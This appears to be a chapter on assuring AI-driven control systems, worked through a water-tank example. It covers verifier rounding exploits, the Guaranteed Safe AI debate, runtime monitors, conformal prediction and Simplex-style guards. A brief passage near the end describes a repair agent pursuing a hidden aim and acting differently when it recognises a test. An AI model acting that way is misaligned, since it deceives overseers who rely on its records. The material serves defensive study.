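Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers happened to compute wider intervals or to add in a different order. The other triggers fired, but the hardest one did not fire in any of the eight environments the team tried, so its row shows a flaw in the verifiers and not yet a working attack.

Rounding can defeat a proof even when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed only the images given to a trained network. They dimmed a picture until an exact verifier only just certified it, used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to a different label, and then made random changes of less than a millionth until rounding changed the label. This produced a pair of nearby images with different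 labels, which the verifier's proof had ruled out. They did this for several ways of running the same network, each of which needed its own images because each rounds differently.

How much rounding errors matter depends on who supplied the weights. Murray tested three normally trained networks on ordinary test images at the usual values of *ε* and found no false certificates. False certificates existed for these networks only for image changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a million times while leaving the exact result almost unchanged. The certifier had been formally proved correct and used exact arithmetic throughout, but it still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images for the altered digit network, at least 24 of them falsely. That network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. For two other networks altered in the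 same way, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the approvals were false. Rounding therefore poses little risk to a waterworks that trains its own pump network, but more to one that buys a network and relies on the seller's certificate.

### Bringing the arithmetic into the proof

One remedy is to remove the ambiguity from the machine. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers, and Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, so its rounding error has a known limit. A designer who needs floating point can fix the order of operations and have the verifier use the same order, number format and rounding rules.

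The other remedy is a certifier that allows for rounding. The real-number check from the previous section accepts a classification when the lead *m* exceeds *L* × *ε*. Murray's version adds a term:

*m* > *L* × *ε* + *δ*,

where *δ* limits how far rounding can move the lead, both at the image itself and at every image within *ε* of it. With a lead of 2, an *L* of 5 and an *ε* of 0.3, the classification is still safe as long as *δ* is below 0.5. In Murray's tests this check rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted. It cost few genuine certificates on any network except one for colour photographs, and extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss there. ERAN, the only comparable public tool Murray knows of, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks once it accounted for rounding at 32 bits, and took over ten times as long.

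Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier that ran the tests is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. So the gap between what was proved and what runs has moved from the network to the certifier, where it is smaller and easier to inspect.

An engineer can often do without any of this for the pump network, because the retrained network keeps *h* + *u* at least 0.1 metres inside the permitted range and rounding errors in a normally trained network of that size are far smaller. The margin does not protect against a network that someone has tampered with.

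### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to build proofs of this kind for much more capable systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system counts as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

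The tank example already has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is the formula for the next level, including the range of demand. The specification is the pair of limits, and the verifier checks one inequality. The dispute is over how far the method can be extended to other systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals "speculative". They argue that conventional safety engineering makes critical components dependable mainly by keeping faults out, which requires a thorough understanding that nobody yet has of learned components. They would therefore tolerate faults in a learned component and surround it with simpler components that are better understood. Their objection to relying on proofs about the network applies less strongly to a pump controller with two inputs than to a language model.

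Other critics focus on the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by proponents, collects Andrew Dickson's objections. He argues that a guarantee can only apply to a simplified picture of the world, and that even a good picture needs detailed data about the starting conditions. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had verified its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He also expects any guarantee about physical behaviour to be approximate and to hold only for short periods. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the proposal to prove that a given piece of DNA is harmless, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

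The proponents accept that a guarantee is relative to a model, but they answer mainly that the model must be sound and need not be exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature, and one that uses ranges instead of exact values doesn't need complete data about the initial state. They also reject the choice between certainty and a rough estimate, since a proof can establish, for example, that the probability of overheating is at most 1%. If a guarantee covers only a short period, operators could approve the system for that period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless a verifier clears it again. During operation, a monitor can compare the plant with the model and hand over to a backup when they diverge.

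The guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI has the form "if the model is right, the system is safe", and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong. One critic, in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and wrongly adds that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

The first point matters most, as the tank example shows. To make the world model true even when a main bursts, an engineer could widen the range of demand to 0.5 metres per step. But then the level can fall from 1 metre to 0.9 metres even with the pump at full power, so no controller can meet the specification. The engineer has to buy a bigger pump, accept a weaker specification or leave burst mains out of the model. A wider model is more likely to be true but less likely to permit a proof. For pumps, valves and railway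 signals, engineers can often find a model that is wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, because people designed the equipment to behave predictably. Nobody has such a model for the effect of an unfamiliar virus on a human body. The proponents' own example, a table-tennis robot, falls between these cases. It learned to play in a simulation that represented the rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the proponents acknowledge that it had no proved limit on its error.

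### What the UK programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme first directed by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and it has since changed direction twice.

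In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved the money and attention to cybersecurity. It again cited the pace of AI progress, and also that powerful models had become openly available, which undercut the plan to release them only behind a verified gatekeeper.

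The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematicians and computer scientists working on languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications, and several of those projects have closed. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes the current call, which funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team attacks each system. Applicants in the latest round were due to hear on 30 November 2026, so there has been little time for results.

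None of this settles the argument with the critics, because ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested guarantees on more physical systems. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still lists water and wastewater operations among many possible applications. Dalrymple suggested demonstrating a verified firewall for the internet links that now connect power grids and water systems. Such a firewall would protect a waterworks' controller from intruders, but not from the controller's own errors.

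### When proofs become cheap

ARIA's expectation about AI proved right for conventional software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well. A model may produce nonsense, but nobody needs to trust it, because a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. If the proof is invalid, the program rejects it and the model has to try again.

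Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved, in 6.5 million lines, the main security properties of the code behind the encrypted messaging system Signal.

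Both projects proved things about compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes, and not just the source code that programmers write. This supports the premise that the proved code is the code that runs. Engineers used to stop at the source code because proofs about machine instructions were so laborious. Now that AI does the labour, they no longer need to trust the compiler, only the processor and the description of how it behaves.

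Anthropic's proofs show that a program will finish without crashing or corrupting memory, but the program could still calculate the wrong answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are also limited to 239 specific entry points and to inputs under 64 megabytes, and they assume a modelled processor and operating system. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, so a reviewer has far less to read, but no automatic check would catch a mistake in those lines.

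Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in formal verification has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells formal verification, which has a commercial interest in this claim because customers will keep paying experts to make those choices. Ammann makes the same point in the ARIA thesis, and wants AI tools that help people examine a specification by producing edge cases and exposing hidden assumptions. Such tools should help, but an AI system that writes both the program and its specification may misunderstand the task the same way in both, and the proof would still succeed.

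These results concern ordinary programs, and a neural network is still hard to verify for the reasons given in the previous section. AI can help by searching for a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function, which is usually much harder to find than to check. But a learned controller also runs alongside a good deal of ordinary software, and a waterworks could benefit soonest from verifying that software, which included the rule that replaced a missing forecast with zeros. An AI system could now probably prove at modest cost that such code never passes on a forecast that the forecasting service did not send, though someone would first have to think of requiring that proof.

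The company has only its flow records to support the claim that the town never draws more than 0.3 metres in ten minutes, and a new housing estate could make those records out of date.

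## Which properties can only be monitored

Analysis of the network cannot establish how much water the town will draw, but a flow meter on the outlet will show when demand exceeds the limit assumed in the proof about the tank. Engineers call a component that makes checks like this during operation a runtime monitor. Some properties can be settled only by monitoring, and there are others for which no monitor can ever give a definite answer.

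### What a finite record can settle

A monitor has only a finite record of a run that may continue for years. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore allows three verdicts on a property. The verdict is "true" if the property will hold however the run continues, "false" if no continuation can satisfy it, and "undecided" otherwise. A property is monitorable if every possible finite record has some finite continuation that would give a verdict of "true" or "false".

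| Property of the tank | Record that shows it is true | Record that shows it is false | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level always stays between 1 and 9 metres | None | One reading of 9.1 | Yes |
| The level reaches 8 metres at some time | One reading of 8.0 | None | Yes |
| The pump keeps starting again, for ever | None | None | No |
| The pump runs at least once in every 24 hours | None | 24 hours with the pump off | Yes |

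A safety property forbids something, so any violation happens at a definite moment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so it can still be met after any wait. No record can prove or disprove the liveness property in the third row, because the pump might stop for good after a year of regular pumping or start again after a year idle. Engineers can usually avoid this problem by setting a deadline, as in the last row, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

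A property can be monitorable even if monitoring can never confirm that it holds. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) makes the point that a finite record can reveal a violation of a safety property but usually cannot show that the property holds. If the tank works perfectly, the verdict on its level limits therefore stays "undecided" for as long as the tank exists. The "pass" in the tank's log at 03:50 means only that the level was within its limits at that moment.

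A proof can sometimes establish a property that a monitor cannot, such as that the pump will always start again as long as demand stays in its range and the equipment works. The retrained network switches the pump off when the level is above 7 metres. With the pump off, the level falls by at least 0.1 metres per step, so it must eventually drop below 7 metres, where the network starts pumping again.

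### Faults that leave no trace

A monitor may also lack the right measurements. Suppose the gauge sticks at 5 metres and the retrained network responds by pumping in 0.2 metres at every step. A healthy tank with a steady demand of 0.2 would produce the same readings and commands, so a monitor that receives only those can never establish that the gauge is stuck. If the real demand is 0.3, the water level falls to its lower limit in 6 hours and 40 minutes.

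A flow meter on the outlet would expose this fault after one step. Bollig calls a fault diagnosable if an observer can always work out eventually that it has occurred, but by then it may be too late. In one of Bollig's example systems, every fault can eventually be detected, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Designers should therefore list the faults they care about before they choose the sensors, and check how quickly each fault would show.

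### Comparing runs and estimating chances

Some requirements compare one run of a system with others. Suppose a water company publishes its total flow every day and has promised a factory that nobody can tell from the figures whether the factory was working. For every day the factory works, there must be a possible day when it is shut that would give the same figures. If last Tuesday has no match so far, one could still appear next week, so a monitor cannot report a violation. It can't report success either, because tomorrow's figures might have no match.

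Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs hyperproperties. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) shows that knowledge of the system can make some of these monitorable. In this example, the company could use a simulator that generates every possible day with the factory shut. If none of them matches last Tuesday, the company has broken its promise. The verdict is reliable only if the simulator leaves out no possible day.

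Monitoring also can't establish with certainty that a system meets a limit on probability. Suppose a regulator requires a tank's chance of overflowing to be below 1 in 1,000 per year. A year without an overflow is likely even if the chance is 1 in 10, and an overflow in the first year could happen even if the tank meets the requirement. Records from many tanks would make the estimate more precise, but never certain.

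### Measuring the margin

If a tank's limit is 9 metres, a yes-or-no check gives the same result at 8.99 metres as at 5. Signal temporal logic, a language for writing rules about measurements that change over time, has a robustness value that measures by how much a signal satisfies or breaks a rule. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces the language to Maler and Nickovic in 2004 and credits the robustness value to Donzé and Maler (2010).

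At any one moment, the tank's margin is the distance to the nearer limit. For the rule that the level *always* stays between 1 and 9 metres, the robustness value *ρ* is the smallest margin in the record:

*ρ* = min over *t* of min(*h*(*t*) − 1, 9 − *h*(*t*)).

Levels of 8.2, 8.7 and 8.9 metres have margins of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, so *ρ* is 0.1 metres. If the next reading is 9.2, *ρ* becomes −0.2. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the rule, a negative value means that it breaks the rule, and zero is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). For a rule that something happens *eventually*, *ρ* is the largest margin instead of the smallest. If the level must exceed 8.5 metres at some time, the first three readings have margins of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so *ρ* is 0.4.

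The tank's level can change by 0.3 metres in one step, so a margin of 0.1 metres does not guarantee that the next reading will be within the limits. The same margin would be ample in a large reservoir whose level moves a millimetre an hour. Margins also have units, so an engineer who combines a level in metres with a pressure in bars has to rescale them first. Otherwise, the smaller number may not be the more urgent one.

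A monitor has to wait before it can judge some rules with deadlines. Suppose a rule says that whenever the level falls below 2 metres, it must be back above 2 metres within an hour. *mstlo* (2026), a program for monitoring such rules, offers both delayed and early verdicts. A delayed verdict comes at the end of the hour. An early verdict can confirm success as soon as the level recovers, but it can't report failure until the hour is up.

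### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

Conditions unlike the training data can ruin a learned component's output, but nobody can define them as a limit on a gauge reading. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tested networks that predict generator settings for a standard 118-point model of a power grid. When power demand rose above the training level, one network's prediction error rose from 0.7% to 78% in a simplified version of the problem. Networks trained with penalties for breaking physical limits did no better at respecting them. The only methods that kept violations low checked or corrected each answer against the limits of the new situation.

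An unfamiliar-input detector, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, examines inputs one at a time. A drift detector compares a batch of recent inputs with an older batch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that a system needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs and drift. At the tank, a single forecast of 0.9 metres is clearly unfamiliar. But after the town builds a new housing estate, every reading might still lie between 0.1 and 0.3 while the average rises from 0.18 to 0.24, and only a comparison of batches would show the change.

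In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

| Monitor | What it checks | Share of the network's errors caught | Correct results wrongly rejected, as a share of all images |
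|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | Whether the aircraft's position and angle suit a landing | 23% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | Whether the image's brightness, colour and detail resemble the training images | 20% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | Whether values inside the network resemble those from correct detections | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | | 48% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors catch far more errors than any one of them alone. But the network had correctly handled about three-quarters of the images that the combination rejected, and Dario and colleagues consider the resulting loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

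They also damaged the images on purpose. With medium or heavy defocus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With medium blur resembling frosted glass, the network's error rate rose to 38.6% and the monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than tuning. Many detectors measure how unsure a network is about which label to choose, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. If a network that classifies camera images at a water intake has only the labels "person" and "empty channel", it might confidently label a deer "person" and trigger no warning. Operators also have to choose a detector separately for each system, because the best one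 in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) changed with the kind of image and the underlying model.

Drift detectors need time to collect a batch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one on programs that screen text for harmful content. The detector compared the distribution of the last 50 or 100 scores with a reference distribution and correctly detected 86.8% of the changes, after an average of about 40 steps with the longer window. At the tank, 40 steps would be nearly seven hours. The changes were large, mostly from harmless text to harmful. On mixed real traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold without recalibration.

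A correct drift alarm gives little indication of how much less reliable a system's predictions have become. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, standard indicators detected a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but the indicators' values were almost unrelated to how much the predictions' reliability fell (the correlation was at most 0.19). An operator should treat such an alarm as a reason to check recent predictions against actual outcomes.

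### Tests on plants and grids

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared eleven detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real liquid-sodium test loop. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the best neural detector flagged all the altered readings when a sensor drifted and 90% when a control loop became unstable. On the sodium loop, the figures were 10% and 1%.

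Older statistical methods held up better. The best of them flagged every altered reading for seven of the nine attacks on the real plant. But for an artificial oscillation in the flow, their detection rate fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the real plant. No detector caught an attacker who replayed old readings in place of live ones, because each replayed value had once been genuine. The real plant ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects learned detectors to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change mode.

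The faults a detector misses also depend on what it measures. One of the eleven detectors measured how fast readings changed, and it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. A detector that compared levels found the same fault easily. Waterworks operators concerned about stuck gauges would want at least one detector that compares levels.

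*GridAnchor* (2026) is a checker for AI agents that help run power networks. When its developers moved it to a different local network and recalibrated it, its false-alarm rate was 5.01%, against a target of 5%. But when they left slow drifts out of its training examples, its detection score for drifts fell from 0.902 to 0.237, where 1 is perfect. A monitor can therefore meet its false-alarm target while missing most faults of one kind, and an owner who tracks only false alarms would not find out.

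### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around the next prediction, with a guarantee about how often such ranges will contain the true value. For example, the water company could use the errors in 99 past demand forecasts to set a range intended to contain the true demand at least 95% of the time.

1. Calculate a score for each past forecast. Here the score is the size of the error.
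2. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 95.
4. Put that score on either side of the next forecast. If the 95th score is 0.04 metres and the forecast is 0.20, the range is 0.16 to 0.24.

If *s*₍ₖ₎ is the score from step 3, the guarantee is

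P(next score ≤ *s*₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − *α*.

It holds for any forecasting method, good or bad, but it requires the scores to be exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines scores as exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in at least 95 of them it falls inside the range.

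The 95% is an average over all conditions. If a quarter of the steps fall in the morning peak, the range could be right 80% of the time during the peak and 100% of the time outside it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a company can get separate guarantees for large groups of cases, such as the peak, but some finer guarantees are impossible without further assumptions.

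Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a working plant. During a heatwave, one large forecasting error tends to follow another, so the order of the errors matters. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing the controller can also break the assumption, because a new control policy may produce different errors from the ones used for calibration. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how a monitor's scores can become dependent on one another when the monitor relies on the errors of a model that keeps adapting.

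In *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026), prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 84% of the time after abrupt changes in simulated data, and 74% of the time on two years of daily bicycle demand. One method raised the figure for simulated data to 89%, but its ranges were 72% wider than those of an ideal method. Such ranges may be too wide for scheduling a pump.

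Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the miss rate after every step:

*α*(next) = *α*(now) + *γ*(*α* − *err*),

where *α* without brackets is the target, *γ* sets the speed of adjustment, and *err* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.05 and a *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen hits cancel one miss. *OmniST* (2026) notes that the long-run miss rate therefore approaches the target for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not.

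A long-run average still allows misses to cluster. *Local Matters* (2026) applied the method to data from the German grid operators 50Hertz and Amprion, and about 60% of the misses coincided with an abrupt rise in the local coverage error. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains that no method can prevent the first miss, because nobody can anticipate a sudden shift and the prediction issued at that moment almost certainly fails. Operators are most likely to need the range at such moments.

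The same calculation can set an alarm threshold. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds *s*₍ₖ₎, its false-alarm rate is at most *α* as long as normal scores remain exchangeable. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 past scores, about a week of readings at the tank. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) suggests tracking the false-alarm rate. If a monitor set to 0.1% starts flagging 1% of ordinary steps, the plant has probably drifted.

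### When most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but the value of an alarm also depends on how rare the hazard is. Suppose a real hazard occurs in 1 of every 100,000 steps and the monitor detects 95% of hazards. In 100,000 steps it will raise 0.95 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.0094,

or about 1 in 106. At the tank, 100,000 steps take almost two years, so the staff would get roughly one false alarm a week and one real alarm every two years. A monitor that makes a decision every 30 seconds, as in Blakely's tests, would raise about three false alarms a day.

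An operator who has investigated a hundred false alarms can reasonably expect the next one to be false, and may respond slowly to a real one. Making the monitor more sensitive barely helps, because even if it caught every hazard, only 1 in 101 alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 1 in 12 alarms real. The absence of an alarm is fairly informative, because the chance that the monitor has missed a hazard in a step without an alarm is about 1 in 2 million.

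Requiring two monitors to agree can help far more. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in a million steps, detection falls to about 90%, and roughly nine alarms in ten are real. But two monitors that use the same gauge will often be wrong at the same time, so one could compare the gauge with its recent history while the other calculates the level from flow meters.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. A hundred false alarms in two years are acceptable if the operator only has to glance at a second gauge, but not if each one shuts down the town's water supply.

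### Sorting a dozen properties

The table sorts twelve properties by the strongest evidence an owner can realistically obtain. "Under monitored assumptions" means that a proof depends on facts about the plant that sensors can check during operation.

| Property | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network never commands more than 0.4 metres per step | Provable in advance | Concerns only the network and a stated range of inputs |
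| A higher level never leads to more pumping | Provable in advance | Same |
| The software never invents a missing forecast | Provable in advance | Concerns ordinary code |
| The tank stays between 1 and 9 metres | Provable under monitored assumptions | Watch demand, pump output and the gauge |
| The pump always starts again | Provable under monitored assumptions | Same; a monitor alone could never settle it |
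| A train stops before a red signal | Provable under monitored assumptions | Watch speed, braking force and grip |
| The town never draws more than 0.3 metres per step | Only monitorable | Depends on what people do |
| The gauge agrees with the flow meters to within 5 centimetres | Only monitorable | Depends on wear and damage |
| No district's yearly hours without power exceed the average by more than 10% | Only monitorable | Depends on faults and shortages |
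| The chance of an overflow is below 1 in 1,000 per year | Neither | One tank's record cannot settle a probability |
| The camera recognises every person in the intake channel | Neither | No formula for "person", and no correct answer to compare with at the time |
| A language-model agent is aiming at what its operators intend | Neither | Different aims can produce the same record |

The row on power cuts concerns load-shedding, in which a grid operator cuts off some districts during a shortage to keep the rest of the grid running. Whether this is fair depends on the measure. An engineer can prove that a program cuts off every district the same number of times. But shortages vary in length, and operators often spare lines that feed hospitals, which also spares the homes on those lines, so districts with equal numbers of cuts can spend very unequal hours without power. The rule in the table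 concerns hours, and an auditor can determine from a year's records whether it was met. A rule that a district's wealth must not affect its treatment would be much harder to check, because the auditor would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the district had been richer.

A person can review the footage later and count the perception mistakes, which gives an error rate for the images reviewed. But the gate has to stay shut while somebody is in the channel, and at that moment the monitor has no correct answer to compare with. A second camera network could supply an answer, but it might miss the same crouching figure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a component guarding a perception system usually needs learned perception of its own. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception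 components report "unknown" when the evidence is poor. A designer can then prove that the gate stays shut after every "unknown", but not that the network will report "unknown" whenever it should. In a narrow setting, the owner may be able to replace correct perception with an easier property, such as detecting that *something* is in the channel. A pressure mat or a light beam across the channel could do this, and it is enough to keep the gate shut.

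As with the stuck gauge, a fault in an agent's aims may not show in its records. Suppose a water company uses a language-model agent to manage pump repairs. An agent that aims to keep pumps healthy and one that aims to close as many work orders as possible will act identically, and leave the same records, until an order can be closed without repairing the pump. The company can create such opportunities in tests, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in service. Reading the agent's written reasoning helps only partly, as the experiments with hints showed. An engineer can expose the gauge's fault with a flow meter, but no instrument yet reads an agent's aims reliably. The company can still monitor the results, for example by checking whether each pump vibrates less after the agent has marked it as repaired.

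## Guarding a learned controller with a simpler one

An alarm helps only if somebody responds in time, and the tank's operator may be an hour's drive away. A guard checks each of the network's outputs and automatically replaces the unsafe ones. Because the guard is much simpler than the network, engineers can prove that it keeps the tank within its limits whatever the network does.

### The Simplex architecture

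The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory line manager who turned down a proven improvement because the last code change had halted the whole process. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority result, which made upgrades even harder. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted the new version, but if they upgraded the majority, one bug could stop the plant.

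Simplex combines two different programs with a switch:

- A high-performance controller normally runs the system. Nobody has to trust it.
- A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- A decision module watches the system and chooses which controller's output reaches the machinery.

Sha and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting its balance. They invited audience members to insert any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

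Sha restated the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. *S3A* (2012) lists uses in pacemakers, avionics and remote-controlled cars, and applies the design to malware-infected controllers. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 research agenda still puts a Simplex layer around systems that contain large AI models.

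The decision module must switch while the backup can still recover. A train may be short of a red signal and already going too fast to stop. If its brakes slow it by *a* and the signal is a distance *s* away, full braking is enough only when its speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*as*.

At 200 metres, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the states that break no limit now from the safe set, which includes only those from which a controller can also avoid breaking a limit later. The tank has no momentum, so its safe set is the whole range from 1 to 9 metres.

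### A proof that ignores the network

The tank's guard calculates the highest and lowest levels that could follow the network's request, using the lowest demand (0.1) and the highest (0.3):

1. Limit the request *u* to between 0 and 0.4, and treat anything that isn't a number as 0.
2. If *h* + *u* − 0.1 is more than 9, stop the pump.
3. If *h* + *u* − 0.3 is less than 1, run the pump at full power.
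4. Otherwise, pass *u* to the pump.

At 8.8 metres, for example, the guard refuses a request for 0.4 because the level could reach 9.1.

The proof is by induction. It shows that if the level is within its limits at one reading, it will also be within them at the next. There are three cases:

- **The guard passes the request.** The next level lies between *h* + *u* − 0.3 and *h* + *u* − 0.1, and the guard has just checked that both are within the limits.
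- **The guard stops the pump.** Since *u* is at most 0.4, the level must have been above 8.7. It falls by 0.1 to 0.3 metres, so it ends between 8.4 and 8.9.
- **The guard runs the pump at full power.** Since *u* is at least 0, the level must have been below 1.3. It rises by 0.1 to 0.3 metres, so it ends between 1.1 and 1.6.

So if the tank starts within its limits, it will be within them at every later reading. The proof does not depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

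The proof fails without step 1. If a faulty network requested 50 metres when the tank stood at 1 metre, the request would fail the check in step 2, so the guard would stop the pump and the level could fall to 0.7 metres.

This guard would have prevented the low tank level that the morning shift found. At 05:50 the level was 1.1 metres, and the network was still keeping the pump off because of a false forecast of zero. The guard doesn't use the forecast and would have run the pump at full power.

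It does use the gauge. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres, the guard has to allow for the worst case in each direction. With a reading of *r*, it accepts a request only when

1.35 ≤ *r* + *u* ≤ 9.05.

The same three cases prove that the tank is safe. The guard now stops the pump only when the true level is above 8.6, and runs it at full power only when the true level is below 1.4, so neither action can break a limit. The guard restricts the network slightly more than before. At a reading of 8.8, for example, the largest request it accepts falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The method works even for a known error of 3.7 metres, but the guard then accepts every request only when the gauge reads exactly 5. A stuck gauge has no known limit on its error, so the proof does not cover it.

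### Shields and safety filters

A guard for rules that depend on timing is hard to write by hand, but an algorithm can generate one, known as a shield, from a formal specification. The idea comes from chip design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to enforce a few critical properties on hardware too complex to verify. One example is a set of traffic lights at a crossing, which must never show green to both roads and must show red to both before the green switches from one road to the other. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the shield chooses the outputs. The shield wins if it can avoid forbidden states for ever. It must also interfere as little as possible, since a shield that held every light at red would be safe but would stop all traffic.

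In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) extended shields to learned controllers. They also use a water tank, which holds 100 litres and has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres. A guard that looked only one second ahead might open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close. They point out that the shield has to stay in place after training, because the network may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield corrected.

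Simplex switches to a safe controller that engineers have already built. With a shield, an algorithm generates both the safe controller and the switching rule (*It's Time to Play Safe*, 2020). According to *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), checking every combination of state and action in advance to build a shield takes a great deal of time and memory, so its method checks only the states that the system could reach soon.

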